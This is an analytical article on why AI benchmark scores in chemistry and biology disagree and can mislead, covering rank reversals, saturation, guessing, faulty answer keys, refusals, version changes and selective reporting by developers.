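Most of GPT-6 Astra's 25-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the structure part, where it scored 48 points higher. Weighted by that part's share of the credit, the difference contributes about 18 points, while selection and prediction together can contribute no more than about 2. OpenAI describes a problem in which a model had to attach two parts to a core and keep a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra built the molecule correctly in all ten attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and made a ring of 15 atoms. After a mistake like that, the rest of a model's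 answer is about the wrong molecule, but this is a different weakness from poor judgment about which compound to pursue.

GPT-6 Astra's score depends on the weights given to the four parts. It would be 71% if all four counted equally, and 49.3% if only selection and prediction counted, with their current relative weights.

That last figure equals the model's score on the internal version in September. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.4% on that version, so the two models were 2 points apart in September and 24 points apart at maximum effort in November. Building structures may have earned little credit on the internal version, though the exact match could be a coincidence.

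### One set of answers, two scores

ChemInsight shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. Its scope and depth scores are both calculated from the same answers, but the depth score rewards completing chains of connected questions.

| Model | Scope score | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.8% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | 21.5% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 20.8% | 6.7% |
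| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 15.1% | 3.4% |
| Ring-1T | 15.1% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| Ling-1T | 12.2% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.6% | 2.4% |

When the same answers were scored for both scope and depth, Gemini 3 Pro's score was 31% higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on scope and 81% higher on depth. In percentage points, however, the gain was larger on scope (6.6) than on depth (4.8).

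Every model scores much lower on depth than on scope, but the ranking barely changes, with only three of the 45 possible pairs of models switching order. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the depth scores are so far roughly proportional to the scope scores, but argue that depth can show differences that scope does not. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are almost level on scope, while GPT-5 is a point ahead on depth. They take this as a sign that GPT-5 can engage more deeply with complex problems, though a one-point lead is weak evidence for that.

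The same models scored differently again on a separate set of 50 single-step questions. Those that reason before answering got about 90% of the property questions right. The ten models scored between 29.4% and 56.6% on converting a compound's common name into SMILES notation.

### Level and ranking

These results mix two kinds of disagreement that need different treatment under the score curve. The first is a difference in level, where one model gets different scores on two benchmarks. A difference in difficulty alone can produce this. gpt-oss-120b's scores of 65.6% on ChemIQ and 18.9% on Ether0 are consistent with a single capability if Ether0 is harder by about one unit, assuming a slope of 2 for both benchmarks.

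Two models change rank when model X beats model Y on one benchmark and loses to it on another. Differences in difficulty alone cannot cause this. If a single number C described each model's capability, its expected score on a benchmark of difficulty D would be σ(α(C − D)). This score rises with C for any D and any positive slope α, so the more capable model would have the higher expected score on every benchmark. Apart from chance, a reversal therefore means that the benchmarks draw on different abilities or that something besides ability affects the scores.

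ML-JKU's results show clear reversals in model rankings between benchmarks. Qwen3-Think-235B beats gpt-oss-120b (run at medium effort) by 29 points on ChemIQ but loses to it by 7 on Ether0. Both models score low on Ether0, so the 7-point gap means that gpt-oss-120b's odds of a correct answer are almost twice as high.

The gap between ChemIQ and Ether0 is also larger for the Qwen3 models than for the gpt-oss models. The odds of a correct answer are between 10 and 19 times higher on ChemIQ than on Ether0 for the three Qwen3 models, and between 2 and 8 times higher for the four gpt-oss entries. If the benchmarks differed only in difficulty and the slopes were equal, this factor would be the same for every model. Ether0 seems to be harder for Qwen3 models in particular, so no single figure for its difficulty fits both families.

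### How often rankings change

The seven entries make 21 pairs. Comparing the order of each pair between every two of the three benchmarks gives 63 comparisons, and the order reverses in 12 of them (19%). ChemIQ and SymMolic agree most, with two reversals in 21 comparisons, and ChemIQ and Ether0 agree least, with six.

Six of the 21 model pairs account for all the reversals. Three of those six depend on a gap of less than 2.5 points on one benchmark and could easily be chance. The other three each compare a Qwen3 model with a gpt-oss model, with Qwen3 ahead on ChemIQ and gpt-oss ahead on Ether0.

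The share of model pairs that change order also depends on which entries are included. With the gpt-oss models at high effort only, one of the ten pairs changes order, compared with four at medium effort. Five models are too few to establish how common reversals are, but the example shows that elicitation can affect how stable a ranking appears, as well as the scores.

ChemInsight allows a similar count, since Hu and colleagues report each model's results on six chemical abilities. Taking every pair of models on every pair of abilities gives 675 comparisons. In 153 of them (23%), the order of the two models reverses from one ability to the other. About half would reverse if the abilities were unrelated. Gemini 3 Pro leads in recognising reaction types, working out structures and calculation. GPT-5 leads in relating structure to properties, predicting which product will form and three-dimensional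 reasoning, but ranks only sixth in calculation. Ling-1T is ninth overall but fifth in calculation, although it earned 0.3% of the points for working out structures.

The calculation ranking is the least reliable, because only 17 of the benchmark's points count towards it. Overlap between the six abilities, however, makes their rankings agree more than they should. The points assigned to these abilities add up to nearly twice the benchmark's total, so many questions apparently count towards several abilities.

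### Evidence that scores rise together

In 25 of the 45 pairs of models on ChemInsight, one model is ahead on all six abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, that would happen in only one or two pairs. The models evidently differ in some general ability, even if the overlapping questions exaggerate the difference.

ChemBench scores show the same pattern. In TakeOverBench's list, each newer Claude model scored higher than the one before, from 47% for Claude 2 to 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among Meta's Llama models, larger ones always scored higher than smaller ones of the same generation. The one exception is GPT-4, which scored 41%, lower than the 47% for its weaker predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

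The pattern extends beyond chemistry. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gives 33 capability results for both that model and GPT-5.6 Sol, in subjects from coding and mathematics to medicine, and GPT-6 Astra does better on all of them. This would be almost impossible if scores in different subjects moved independently. However, OpenAI chose which results to publish, and a company has little reason to feature a benchmark on which its new model did worse than the old one. The comparison with a rival's model is less one-sided, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 does better than GPT-6 Astra on two of the 16 capability results they have in common.

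A general factor is most useful for distinguishing models that differ widely. Eight of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ChemInsight ranking change order on at least one ability, compared with only 12 of the other 36 pairs. New releases are usually compared with close competitors or immediate predecessors, and the choice of benchmark most affects which model scores higher in these comparisons. In biology, for example, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from the model's predecessors across several benchmarks and no distinct step up.

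## Why do two benchmarks of the same subject disagree?

Two chemistry benchmarks may disagree because they test different chemistry, but often the difference comes from how their makers chose the questions, wrote down the molecules or marked the answers. Some of these causes, such as saturation, guessing and, for the most part, wrong answer keys, affect every model in much the same way. They change the scores and the gaps between them, but not the ranking. Answer format, leaked questions, molecular notation, tools and refusals tend to favour some models over others, and only causes of this kind can put the weaker model ahead.

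### Saturation

Scores level off near 100%, so strong models get similar scores on an easy benchmark. ChemPro, the school chemistry benchmark, shows this across its difficulty tiers. In Baranwal and Vyas's multiple-choice results, OpenAI's o1 led Falcon3 7B Instruct, a small open model, by 5 points on each of the two easiest tiers, 15 on the third and 18 on the hardest. On the second tier, seven models, from one with 14 billion parameters up to o1, all scored 99%.

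Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a test for saturation. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are near the highest score yet reached and nobody can reliably tell them apart. If s₁ is the best score, s₅ the fifth best and n the number of items, they treat the gap as possible chance when

s₁ − s₅ ≤ 1.96 × √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n]

However, they set n to the square root of the actual number of items, so 2,500 items count as 50. Otherwise, the largest benchmarks, with hundreds of thousands of items, would almost never look saturated. By this method, nearly half of the 60 text benchmarks they studied are saturated, and older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated.

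Using the square root of the number of items makes the test more likely to classify a benchmark as saturated. On ChemPro's hardest tier, the top five models scored between 71% and 76%. Even if only half of the tier's 2,315 questions are multiple-choice, that gap is 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably a real difference. With the square root, the same gap is only about half a standard error. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated the calculation with the full number of items, more than 80% of the benchmarks moved to a different saturation category, but their order from least to most saturated barely changed. The method is therefore better for comparing how saturated two benchmarks are than for determining whether either is saturated.

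Once the leading models score within a point or two of each other on a saturated benchmark, a few badly written questions can change which one ranks first, even though saturation itself gives no model an advantage.

### Guessing

At the other end of the curve, multiple-choice benchmarks have a floor. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction p of the questions and guesses blindly among k options on the rest. Its expected score is p + (1 − p)/k. Solving for p gives the usual correction:

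p = (score − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 40% on four-option questions becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 20%. A model could therefore score 40% on a four-option benchmark and 20% on one with open answers, even if it knows the chemistry in both equally well.

On a four-option benchmark, the correction widens every gap between models by a third but never changes their order. On ChemPro's hardest tier, o1's 76% becomes 68% and Falcon3's 58% becomes 44%, so o1's lead grows from 18 points to 24. The correction assumes that a model guesses blindly when it doesn't know the answer. A model that ruled out two wrong options on every question and guessed between the other two would score 50%. Its corrected score would be 33%, even though it knew none of the answers for certain.

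The guessing floor also helps reveal faults in testing. A model guessing at random on WMDP-Chem, a hazard benchmark of 408 four-option questions, would score between 21% and 29% about 95% of the time. A score well below that range suggests that something is preventing the model's answers from being counted. In a supplementary ChemPro test of seven models, Qwen3-8B scored 13.8% on the hardest tier's multiple-choice questions, or minus 15% after correcting for guessing. All seven scored between 39% and 52% on the second tier, where older open models with seven billion parameters had reached 94%. A fault in running or marking the test is a more plausible explanation than the models not knowing ninth-grade chemistry.

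### Wrong answer keys

The best-studied case of wrong answers in a benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, about 7% of them in chemistry. In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research agents, used a literature-searching agent and independent experts to check 321 of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

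HLE's makers, led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, replied in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). In their review of a biology, chemistry and health subset, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. For the whole public benchmark, they estimated 15.4%. They argued that checking such questions takes several experts and a chance for the question's writer to respond, because one reviewer can easily miss a decisive old paper. Some answers also come from the question writers' laboratory experience, which outsiders can't easily verify.

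The two sides were partly measuring different things, because an answer can conflict with published papers and still be right. But if only someone's unpublished experience supports it, a model that gives the published answer has not shown poor chemistry. Even at the makers' figure of 18% wrong answer keys, a perfect chemist would score about 82%. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) similarly found wrong or physically impossible reference answers in 16 of 99 closely reviewed HLE questions.

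HLE's selection rule helps explain the errors. The makers sent a question to human reviewers only if leading models had failed it, and models usually "fail" a question whose key is wrong. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts and sent about 13,000 questions to review. Suppose each attempt was a different question, 5% had wrong keys, and nearly all of those got through. Wrong keys would then make up about 3,500 of the 13,000, or about 27%. Human reviewers checked the questions, but the makers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

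In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how much such errors matter when people compare models. Experts checked the whole benchmark, accepting 668 questions unchanged, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 unresolved. Many repairs affected only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring. The researchers then tested the same models on text-only questions from both the original and revised versions.

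| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Flawed questions, original | Flawed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
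| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Every model gained between about 8 and 11.5 points, and no model overtook another, but DeepSeek-V3.2 narrowed its gap with Qwen3-Max-Thinking from 5 points to less than 2. On the flawed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. A benchmark with a higher share of incorrect answer keys, or with closer scores between models, could well have ranked the models in the wrong order.

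The corrected scores may be somewhat too high, because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to find suspicious questions and to suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but the new keys may still favour the answers models tend to give. The gains in chemistry were smaller than in physics or biology. In the chemistry problems, most faults in the wording were notation errors, while most faults in the answers were plain mistakes.

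HLE's selection rule also biases comparisons between models. A text-only question with an exact answer was eligible only if six particular models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all got it wrong. Those three scored 2.7%, 4.1% and 8.0%, and the makers acknowledge that the scores are low partly because they had removed questions the models could answer. A model that wasn't used in the filtering therefore has an advantage unrelated to ability, which can be eliminated only by comparing the models on questions that weren't selected this way.

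### Answer format and marking

Guessing can explain much of why multiple-choice questions look easier than open ones. The table shows average scores on ChemPro's hardest tier, with a correction for guessing added.

| Field | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, corrected for guessing | Numerical problems, tolerant marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | 71.2% | 61.6% | 60.0% |
| Inorganic chemistry | 59.1% | 45.5% | 47.8% |
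| Organic chemistry | 50.1% | 33.5% | 45.5% |
| Physical chemistry | 56.7% | 42.3% | 52.3% |

Before the correction, the models did better on multiple choice in all four fields, but afterwards they did better on the numerical problems in three of them. The two formats contain different questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of format. The marking of the numerical answers was also generous.

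Baranwal and Vyas's tolerant rule accepts a number if it differs from the key by no more than a tenth of the average of the two. If the right answer is 10.00, anything from about 9.05 to 11.05 passes. That is sensible for a calculation with rounded constants, but less so for a counting problem, where a model that counted 17 or 19 atoms instead of 18 would get full marks. Their exact rule can be too strict, since it rejects 9.99. They intend exact marking to show precision and tolerant marking to show understanding. A model that picks the right method but does careless arithmetic will gain more from tolerance than one that calculates accurately, so the choice of rule can favour one model over the other.

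Marking written answers can introduce further errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined an automatic marker on a 41-item benchmark of questions about business documents. In most of its errors, the marker failed correct answers because their wording was not on its list. On one item it passed 12 of 36 answers, all from three companies whose models happened to add a detail that the question had not asked for. The other three companies' models scored zero on that item. The marker gave the same verdicts every time it ran, so repeating the test would not have revealed the fault.

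*ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested six models on tasks for emergency crews who deal with chemical accidents, and scored their written safety advice in two ways. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 79.9%, within a point of the best model, on how closely its text resembled the official guidebook. But when another language model judged the same advice for correctness, Phi-4 came last with 25.2%, less than half the top score.

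A trained emergency technician checked a sample of the judge's marks and agreed with 94.8% of those for Phi-4 but only 76.0% of those for GPT-4o. Phi-4 had the highest marks of the three models in that sample, the reverse of the main result, so the sample or the scale must have differed from that used for the main result. Such checks should cover every model in the comparison, because a judge's reliability can vary between models.

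### Surface cues and leaked questions

A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly without knowing any chemistry, because question writers often make the right option longer or more precise than the wrong ones. In one of ChEmREF's sample exam questions, about how often drivers should check their tyres, the right option is the longest and the only one that contains numbers. Such patterns raise scores most for models that have learned to exploit them.

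Evaluators can test whether the answer options contain clues by hiding the question and showing only the options. With four options, a score well above 25% means that they do. "Humanity's Last Exam" used a different safeguard, encouraging question writers to revise a question when a model chose the correct answer for the wrong reasons, for example by changing the number of options.

Leaked questions are a greater threat to comparisons, because a question may be in one model's training data and absent from another's. Surana and colleagues took their 865 exam questions from a public quiz website, then searched four large open collections of training text for exact copies. They found none, but this is only weak evidence against leakage, because an exact search misses reworded questions and a developer may have trained its model on pages outside those collections.

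Baranwal and Vyas tested whether GPT-4o had already seen the questions in ChemPro. They gave it the beginnings of questions to see if it would complete them, and also tried paraphrases, changed numbers and new questions on the same concepts. About 8% of the questions showed signs of exposure. If a model would otherwise score 60% and gets every leaked question right, a leak of that size adds about 3 points, which is too little to explain a large gap but enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores. The result applies only to GPT-4o, and a newer model may have seen more of the questions because the exam papers used for the hardest tier are public.

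A private set of similar questions, such as HLE's, allows a stronger check, because a model that does much better on the public questions has probably seen them. However, Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks saturated no more slowly than public ones, though this comparison is weak because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

### How the molecule is written

Chemists can identify the same substance by a common name, a systematic name, a formula, a drawing or a text code such as SMILES. ChEmREF tested how well models translate between these forms for 100 hazardous materials. "Structured" forms, such as systematic names and SMILES, follow fixed rules. "Everyday" forms include common names and the four-digit numbers that identify dangerous goods in transport.

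| Model | Structured to structured | To or from common names |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 97.2% | 48.7% |
| Phi-3 | 93.7% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 93.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 68.0% |
| Med42 | 88.7% | 61.9% |
| ChemLLM | 79.9% | 56.8% |

Phi-4 ranks first in one column and last in the other. Nine of the 15 pairs of models change order, a larger share than between any two chemistry benchmarks on the ML-JKU leaderboard. Surana and colleagues suggest that a model can work out structured translations step by step but has to remember a common name. If so, a benchmark that describes molecules in SMILES would favour a different model from one that uses names.

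The columns differ in prompting as well as notation. The models saw a worked example and reasoned step by step for structured translations, but answered directly for common names. Some of the reversals also depend on gaps of a point or less. A cleaner test would ask each model the same chemical question in two notations and change nothing else.

Marking also contributes to the disagreement. A molecule can have many valid SMILES strings (ethanol is CCO or OCC), but ChEmREF accepts only the one in the PubChem database. One of its sample questions gives a molecular formula and asks for the SMILES string, although seven different molecules share that formula. Software that converts equivalent strings to a standard form would let ChEmREF accept any valid string for the expected molecule, but the formula question would still need rewriting.

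Images can create even sharper differences between models. About 14% of HLE's questions require an image. DeepSeek-R1 could not process images, so its published score of 8.5% covers only the text questions, while the scores beside it cover the whole benchmark. Evaluators can make the scores comparable by also reporting every model's score on the text-only questions.

### Tools and reasoning effort

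Two benchmarks can disagree about a model because only one of them allows software tools. How much the tools help depends on the questions. ChemCrow, an agent that lets a language model use chemistry tools, scored 97%, 98%, 84% and 68% on ChemPro's four multiple-choice tiers, while GPT-4o without the tools scored 95%, 98%, 84% and 71%. The tools made little difference, apparently because ChemPro's school problems rarely require them. They would probably make a large difference on questions about a molecule's weight or number of rings, like those in ChemAbacus.

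Reasoning effort has a similar effect. On HLE, the accuracy of several reasoning models rose steadily each time their output doubled in length, up to about 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and then fell. Models probably write most on the questions they find hardest, so the fall doesn't prove that longer reasoning lowers accuracy. But length limits can affect scores. ChemPro stopped reasoning models at 10,000 tokens, which could lower the score of a model that reasons at length more than that of a model that answers briefly.

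Even the wording of the instructions favours some models. In ChEmREF's pilot study, changing the prompt style improved ChemLLM's translations of hazardous materials by up to 14%, while Phi-4's results hardly changed. Evaluators can detect all of these effects by rerunning each model with different tools, limits and prompts, and comparing the models both at a common setting and at each model's best settings.

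### Refusals counted as wrong answers

Most scoring programs count a refusal as a wrong answer. If a model refuses a fraction r of the questions and answers a fraction a of the others correctly, its score is (1 − r) × a. If two models are each right on 80% of the questions they answer, but one answers everything and the other refuses a tenth of the questions, the first scores 80% and the second scores 72%. On a score curve with a slope of 2, that difference looks like a capability gap of 0.22 units, or about five months of progress at the recent pace, even though the results don't show that the second model knows less.

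On ChemAbacus, refusals limited Claude Fable 5's score to 95% at low reasoning effort and 91% at high effort. The additional refusals at high effort could have hidden a gain of 3 or 4 points from better chemistry.

Evaluators can deal with this by publishing the number of refusals and reporting each score as a range. The lower limit counts every refusal as wrong and the upper limit counts every refusal as right, so the cautious model in the example would have a range of 72% to 82%. The other model's 80% falls inside that range, so evaluators cannot tell from the benchmark which model knows more. Accuracy on the answered questions alone is a fair estimate only if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest. That is doubtful on a hazard benchmark, where a model may well refuse the most specialised questions first.

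## How can a model seem to gain or lose capability when only the benchmark has changed?

When a new model comes out, readers usually compare its score with the one its predecessor got at its own launch. If the developer changed the benchmark in between, the difference between those scores has two parts:

reported change = (new model − old model, both on the new benchmark) + (old model on the new benchmark − old model on the old benchmark)

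Only the first part comes from the models. The second would appear even if the developer had released the same model twice.

Comparing scores across the two versions of MedChemBench exaggerates the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.4% on the September version and GPT-6 Astra scored 83.8% on the November version, a difference of 36 points. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.8% on the November version, so about 12 of those points came from the change of version (and perhaps from slightly different effort settings).

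The second part can also be negative, in which case it hides a real gain or makes it look like a loss.

### New benchmarks, versions and subsets

Developers often replace a benchmark once it is saturated. On the imaginary easy benchmark described earlier, a model with a capability of 2.0 scored 95.3%. If its developer then switched to the well-matched benchmark with a slope of 2, a successor with a capability of 2.5 would score 62.2%. The score would fall by 33 points although the model had improved. Switching to easier questions can raise the score of a model that has not improved. If the difficulty dropped from 2.25 to 1.75, a model that stayed at 2.0 would go from 37.8% to 62.2%.

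When a benchmark changes but keeps its name, readers can easily miss that the old and new scores aren't comparable. In August 2026, the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) gave the model a rating of 1,753 on GDPval, a test of office work. When Grok 4.7 came out in September, *Introducing Grok 4.7*, an announcement from Cursor, the software company that helped train it, rated the new model at 1,695 and Grok 4.6 at 1,605. Grok 4.7 had therefore gained 90 points on Cursor's scale, but it would seem to have lost 58 if its rating were compared with the one in the model card. GDPval ratings come from comparing models' work in pairs, so a different set of models or a revised method of judging could have shifted the whole scale.

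The choice of subset can have the same effect. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a biological benchmark from SecureBio, tests whether models can find out what went wrong in laboratory procedures. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported 61% for Grok 4.1 and 60% for Grok 4, using only the questions without images. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported 54% for the next model, 7 points below Grok 4.1's published score. However, the same document lists Grok 4 at 55%, without explaining the lower figure or mentioning a text-only subset. xAI probably added the questions with images. Whichever questions xAI used, the new model scored about the same as Grok 4 on them.

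Safeguard benchmarks have the same problem. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI found that its earlier refusal results covered only the English prompts, although the benchmark has six languages. Grok 4 had answered 0% of the harmful requests, and Grok 4.1 in its thinking mode answered 7%. xAI warned that the figures are not directly comparable, so they don't show how much of the rise, if any, reflects a more compliant model.

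### The o1 and o3 case

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, documented a case in which a new model seemed to have improved under one answer format but not another. The case comes from biology, but the same thing could happen with a chemistry benchmark.

In April 2025, OpenAI published its safety tests of o3, including results on the VCT in a single-answer format, in which the model picks one correct option. o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio then published its recommended format, in which a model must identify all the correct options, and tested both models with it. o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A reader would conclude from OpenAI's results that o3 was no better than o1 at solving virology problems, while SecureBio's results showed a gain of 9 percentage points.

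Reed and colleagues suggest that models may have saturated the easier format. That is possible, but 59% is a surprisingly low score to level off at, because gains should be easiest to see near the middle of the score curve. If both formats measured the same ability with the same slope, a rise from 35% to 44% on one would correspond to a rise from 59% to about 68% on the other. Saturation could explain the tie only if something else, such as many faulty questions, kept good models from scoring above about 59%.

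Besides the difference in format, OpenAI had used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, and the two organisations may have prompted the models differently. The measured gain depended on the version of the test, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

The 9-point gain is not necessarily a more accurate measure than the tie, either. Suppose each question had five options and a model classified each one independently. A model that classified 81% of the options correctly would get all five right on 35% of questions, and one that classified 85% correctly would do so on 44%. Requiring all five to be right would turn a 4-point difference in accuracy on individual options into a 9-point difference in score.

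A model can also seem to pass the human baseline because it was tested in an easier format than the humans were. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Google DeepMind's VCT results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's score came from the single-answer format, but the only available expert baseline came from the harder multiple-response format. Reed and colleagues point out this mismatch, which makes Gemini look better against the experts than it should.

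OpenAI stated which format it used but did not discuss how the choice might affect the result. Its reporting was better for ProtocolQA, another biology test, where it clearly explained that it had replaced multiple choice with open answers. Elicitation is even harder for readers to check. Reed and colleagues examined reports on three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that none fully described the elicitation used.

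### Changed elicitation

xAI has published scores on WMDP-Chem, the public hazard benchmark, for a series of Grok models. The first two rows come from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), and the score for Grok 4.5 comes from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026).

| Model | Published | WMDP-Chem score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, programming interface | August 2025 | 83% |
| Grok 4, consumer website | August 2025 | 85% |
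| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 84% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 90% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 87.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 85.3% |

xAI tested Grok 4 both through the programming interface that outside developers use and on its website, so the model has two scores. xAI compared Grok 4.1's 84% with the lower score and showed a 1-point gain, but comparing it with the website score would have shown a 1-point loss. On the VCT, Grok 4 scored 60% through the programming interface and 71% on the website, so Grok 4.1's 61% was either 1 point better or 10 points worse. The website version may have had different instructions or extra tools, but xAI does not explain the difference.

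The reasoning effort used in testing can also change between releases. The table in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) compares the new model at extra-high effort with Grok 4.6 at high effort. On EEBench, a test of circuit design, the new model scored 64% and the old one 53%. But SpaceXAI had reported in August that Grok 4.6 scored 60% at extra-high effort, so the gain at equal effort is 4 points rather than 11.

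Sometimes readers cannot tell whether the test conditions changed. An earlier version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* described the WMDP tests as run with safeguards active. The July 20 revision describes them as run without safeguards, yet the chemistry score is 87.3% in both. If the earlier description was right, refusals may have lowered that score. Because SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.6 without safeguards, the drop in knowledge from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 could then be larger than the published 2 points.

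### Chance

Those 2 points may also mean nothing at all. WMDP-Chem has 408 questions, and the two scores match 356 and 348 correct answers, a difference of eight questions. Another set of 408 equally suitable questions would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies in this way. For the gap between two scores s₁ and s₂ on n questions, treating the two runs as independent, it is

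√[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)) / n] = √[(0.873 × 0.127 + 0.853 × 0.147) / 408] ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. The observed gap is smaller than one standard error. A 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from a loss of nearly 7 points to a gain of nearly 3. To distinguish a 2-point gap from zero at that level of confidence, a benchmark would need about 2,270 questions.

This calculation is too pessimistic, because it treats the models as though they had answered unrelated sets of questions. Both answered the same ones, and presumably both got most of the easy ones right and stumbled on many of the same hard ones. Questions on which they agree add nothing to the gap. What matters is how the remaining questions split. If only Grok 4.5 was right on b questions and only Grok 4.6 was right on c, then the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

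√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

The published scores determine that b − c is 8, but not what b + c is. The table shows what a few possible values of b + c would imply.

| Questions on which the models differ | Only Grok 4.5 right | Only Grok 4.6 right | Standard error | Chance of a split this uneven between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.8 points | 2% |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 1.1 points | 12% |
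| 40 | 24 | 16 | 1.5 points | 27% |
| 96 | 52 | 44 | 2.4 points | About 47% |

The last row is roughly what the independent calculation assumes. The same 2-point drop would be fairly good evidence that Grok 4.6 is worse on this material if the models differed on only ten questions, but weak evidence if they differed on 40. SpaceXAI publishes only the totals, so outsiders cannot tell which row is closest.

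In the longer series, Grok 4.20's 90% is about 2.9 standard errors above Grok 4's 83%, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise, although changed settings still might. The later fall from 90% to 85.3% is about 2 standard errors, which would be borderline on its own. But this comparison starts from the highest score in the series, which is also the one most likely to have been raised by luck, so some decline afterwards would be normal even if the models' knowledge of chemistry had not changed.

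Chance can hide a gain as well. Suppose a new model would score 3 points higher than the old one over all possible questions of this kind. With a standard error of 2.4 points, it would still score lower in about one comparison in ten. For the comparison of o1 and o3, the same formula gives a standard error of about 4 points if the test had 300 questions. Chance alone would then be unlikely to produce the 9-point gain, but a tie between models that really differed by 4 or 5 points would not be surprising.

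### Reporting only some results

Developers usually run more tests than they feature, and their choice of which to feature can determine whether a model appears to have gained or lost capability. Some of Grok 4.6's biology and chemistry results rose and others fell, and only one of the six knowledge and skill tests below is about chemistry.

| Benchmark | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
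| LAB-Bench (practical laboratory skills) | 71.1% | 80.7% | +9.6 |
| VCT | 65.5% | 67.4% | +1.9 |
| BixBench (computational biology) | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0 |
| WMDP-Bio | 90.9% | 90.0% | −0.9 |
| WMDP-Chem | 87.3% | 85.3% | −2.0 |
| ProtocolQA, open answers | 87.0% | 79.6% | −7.4 |

The average change over all six results is a gain of 0.2 points. The three best alone would give an average gain of 3.8 points, and the three worst an average loss of 3.4. SpaceXAI published all six, but its summary mentions the small rise on the VCT and better general biological knowledge and omits the drops in chemistry and on ProtocolQA.

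A result can also disappear between releases. Grok 4.1 scored 37% on BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, down from Grok 4's 47%. xAI then left the benchmark out of its report on the next release. It gives no reason, and the omission may be innocent, but readers can't tell from that report whether the decline continued.

Choosing which benchmarks to report can make chance look like improvement. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and its developer compares them on ten unrelated benchmarks, where each measured gain has a standard error of 2.4 points. The largest of the ten gains will average about 3.7 points by luck alone. The chance that at least one gain will exceed 1.96 standard errors is 22%, and a developer who published only that one could call it statistically significant.

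Averaging many tasks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Position*, the 2026 paper on state-of-the-art claims, compared pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards and applied three fairly lenient checks to the model with the better average. That model had to have an average lead greater than a fifth of the lead's typical variation across tasks, win on more than 60% of tasks, and stay ahead when any fifth of the tasks was removed. It failed at least one check in more than half of the comparisons. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, and using 57 subjects instead of 7 made little difference.

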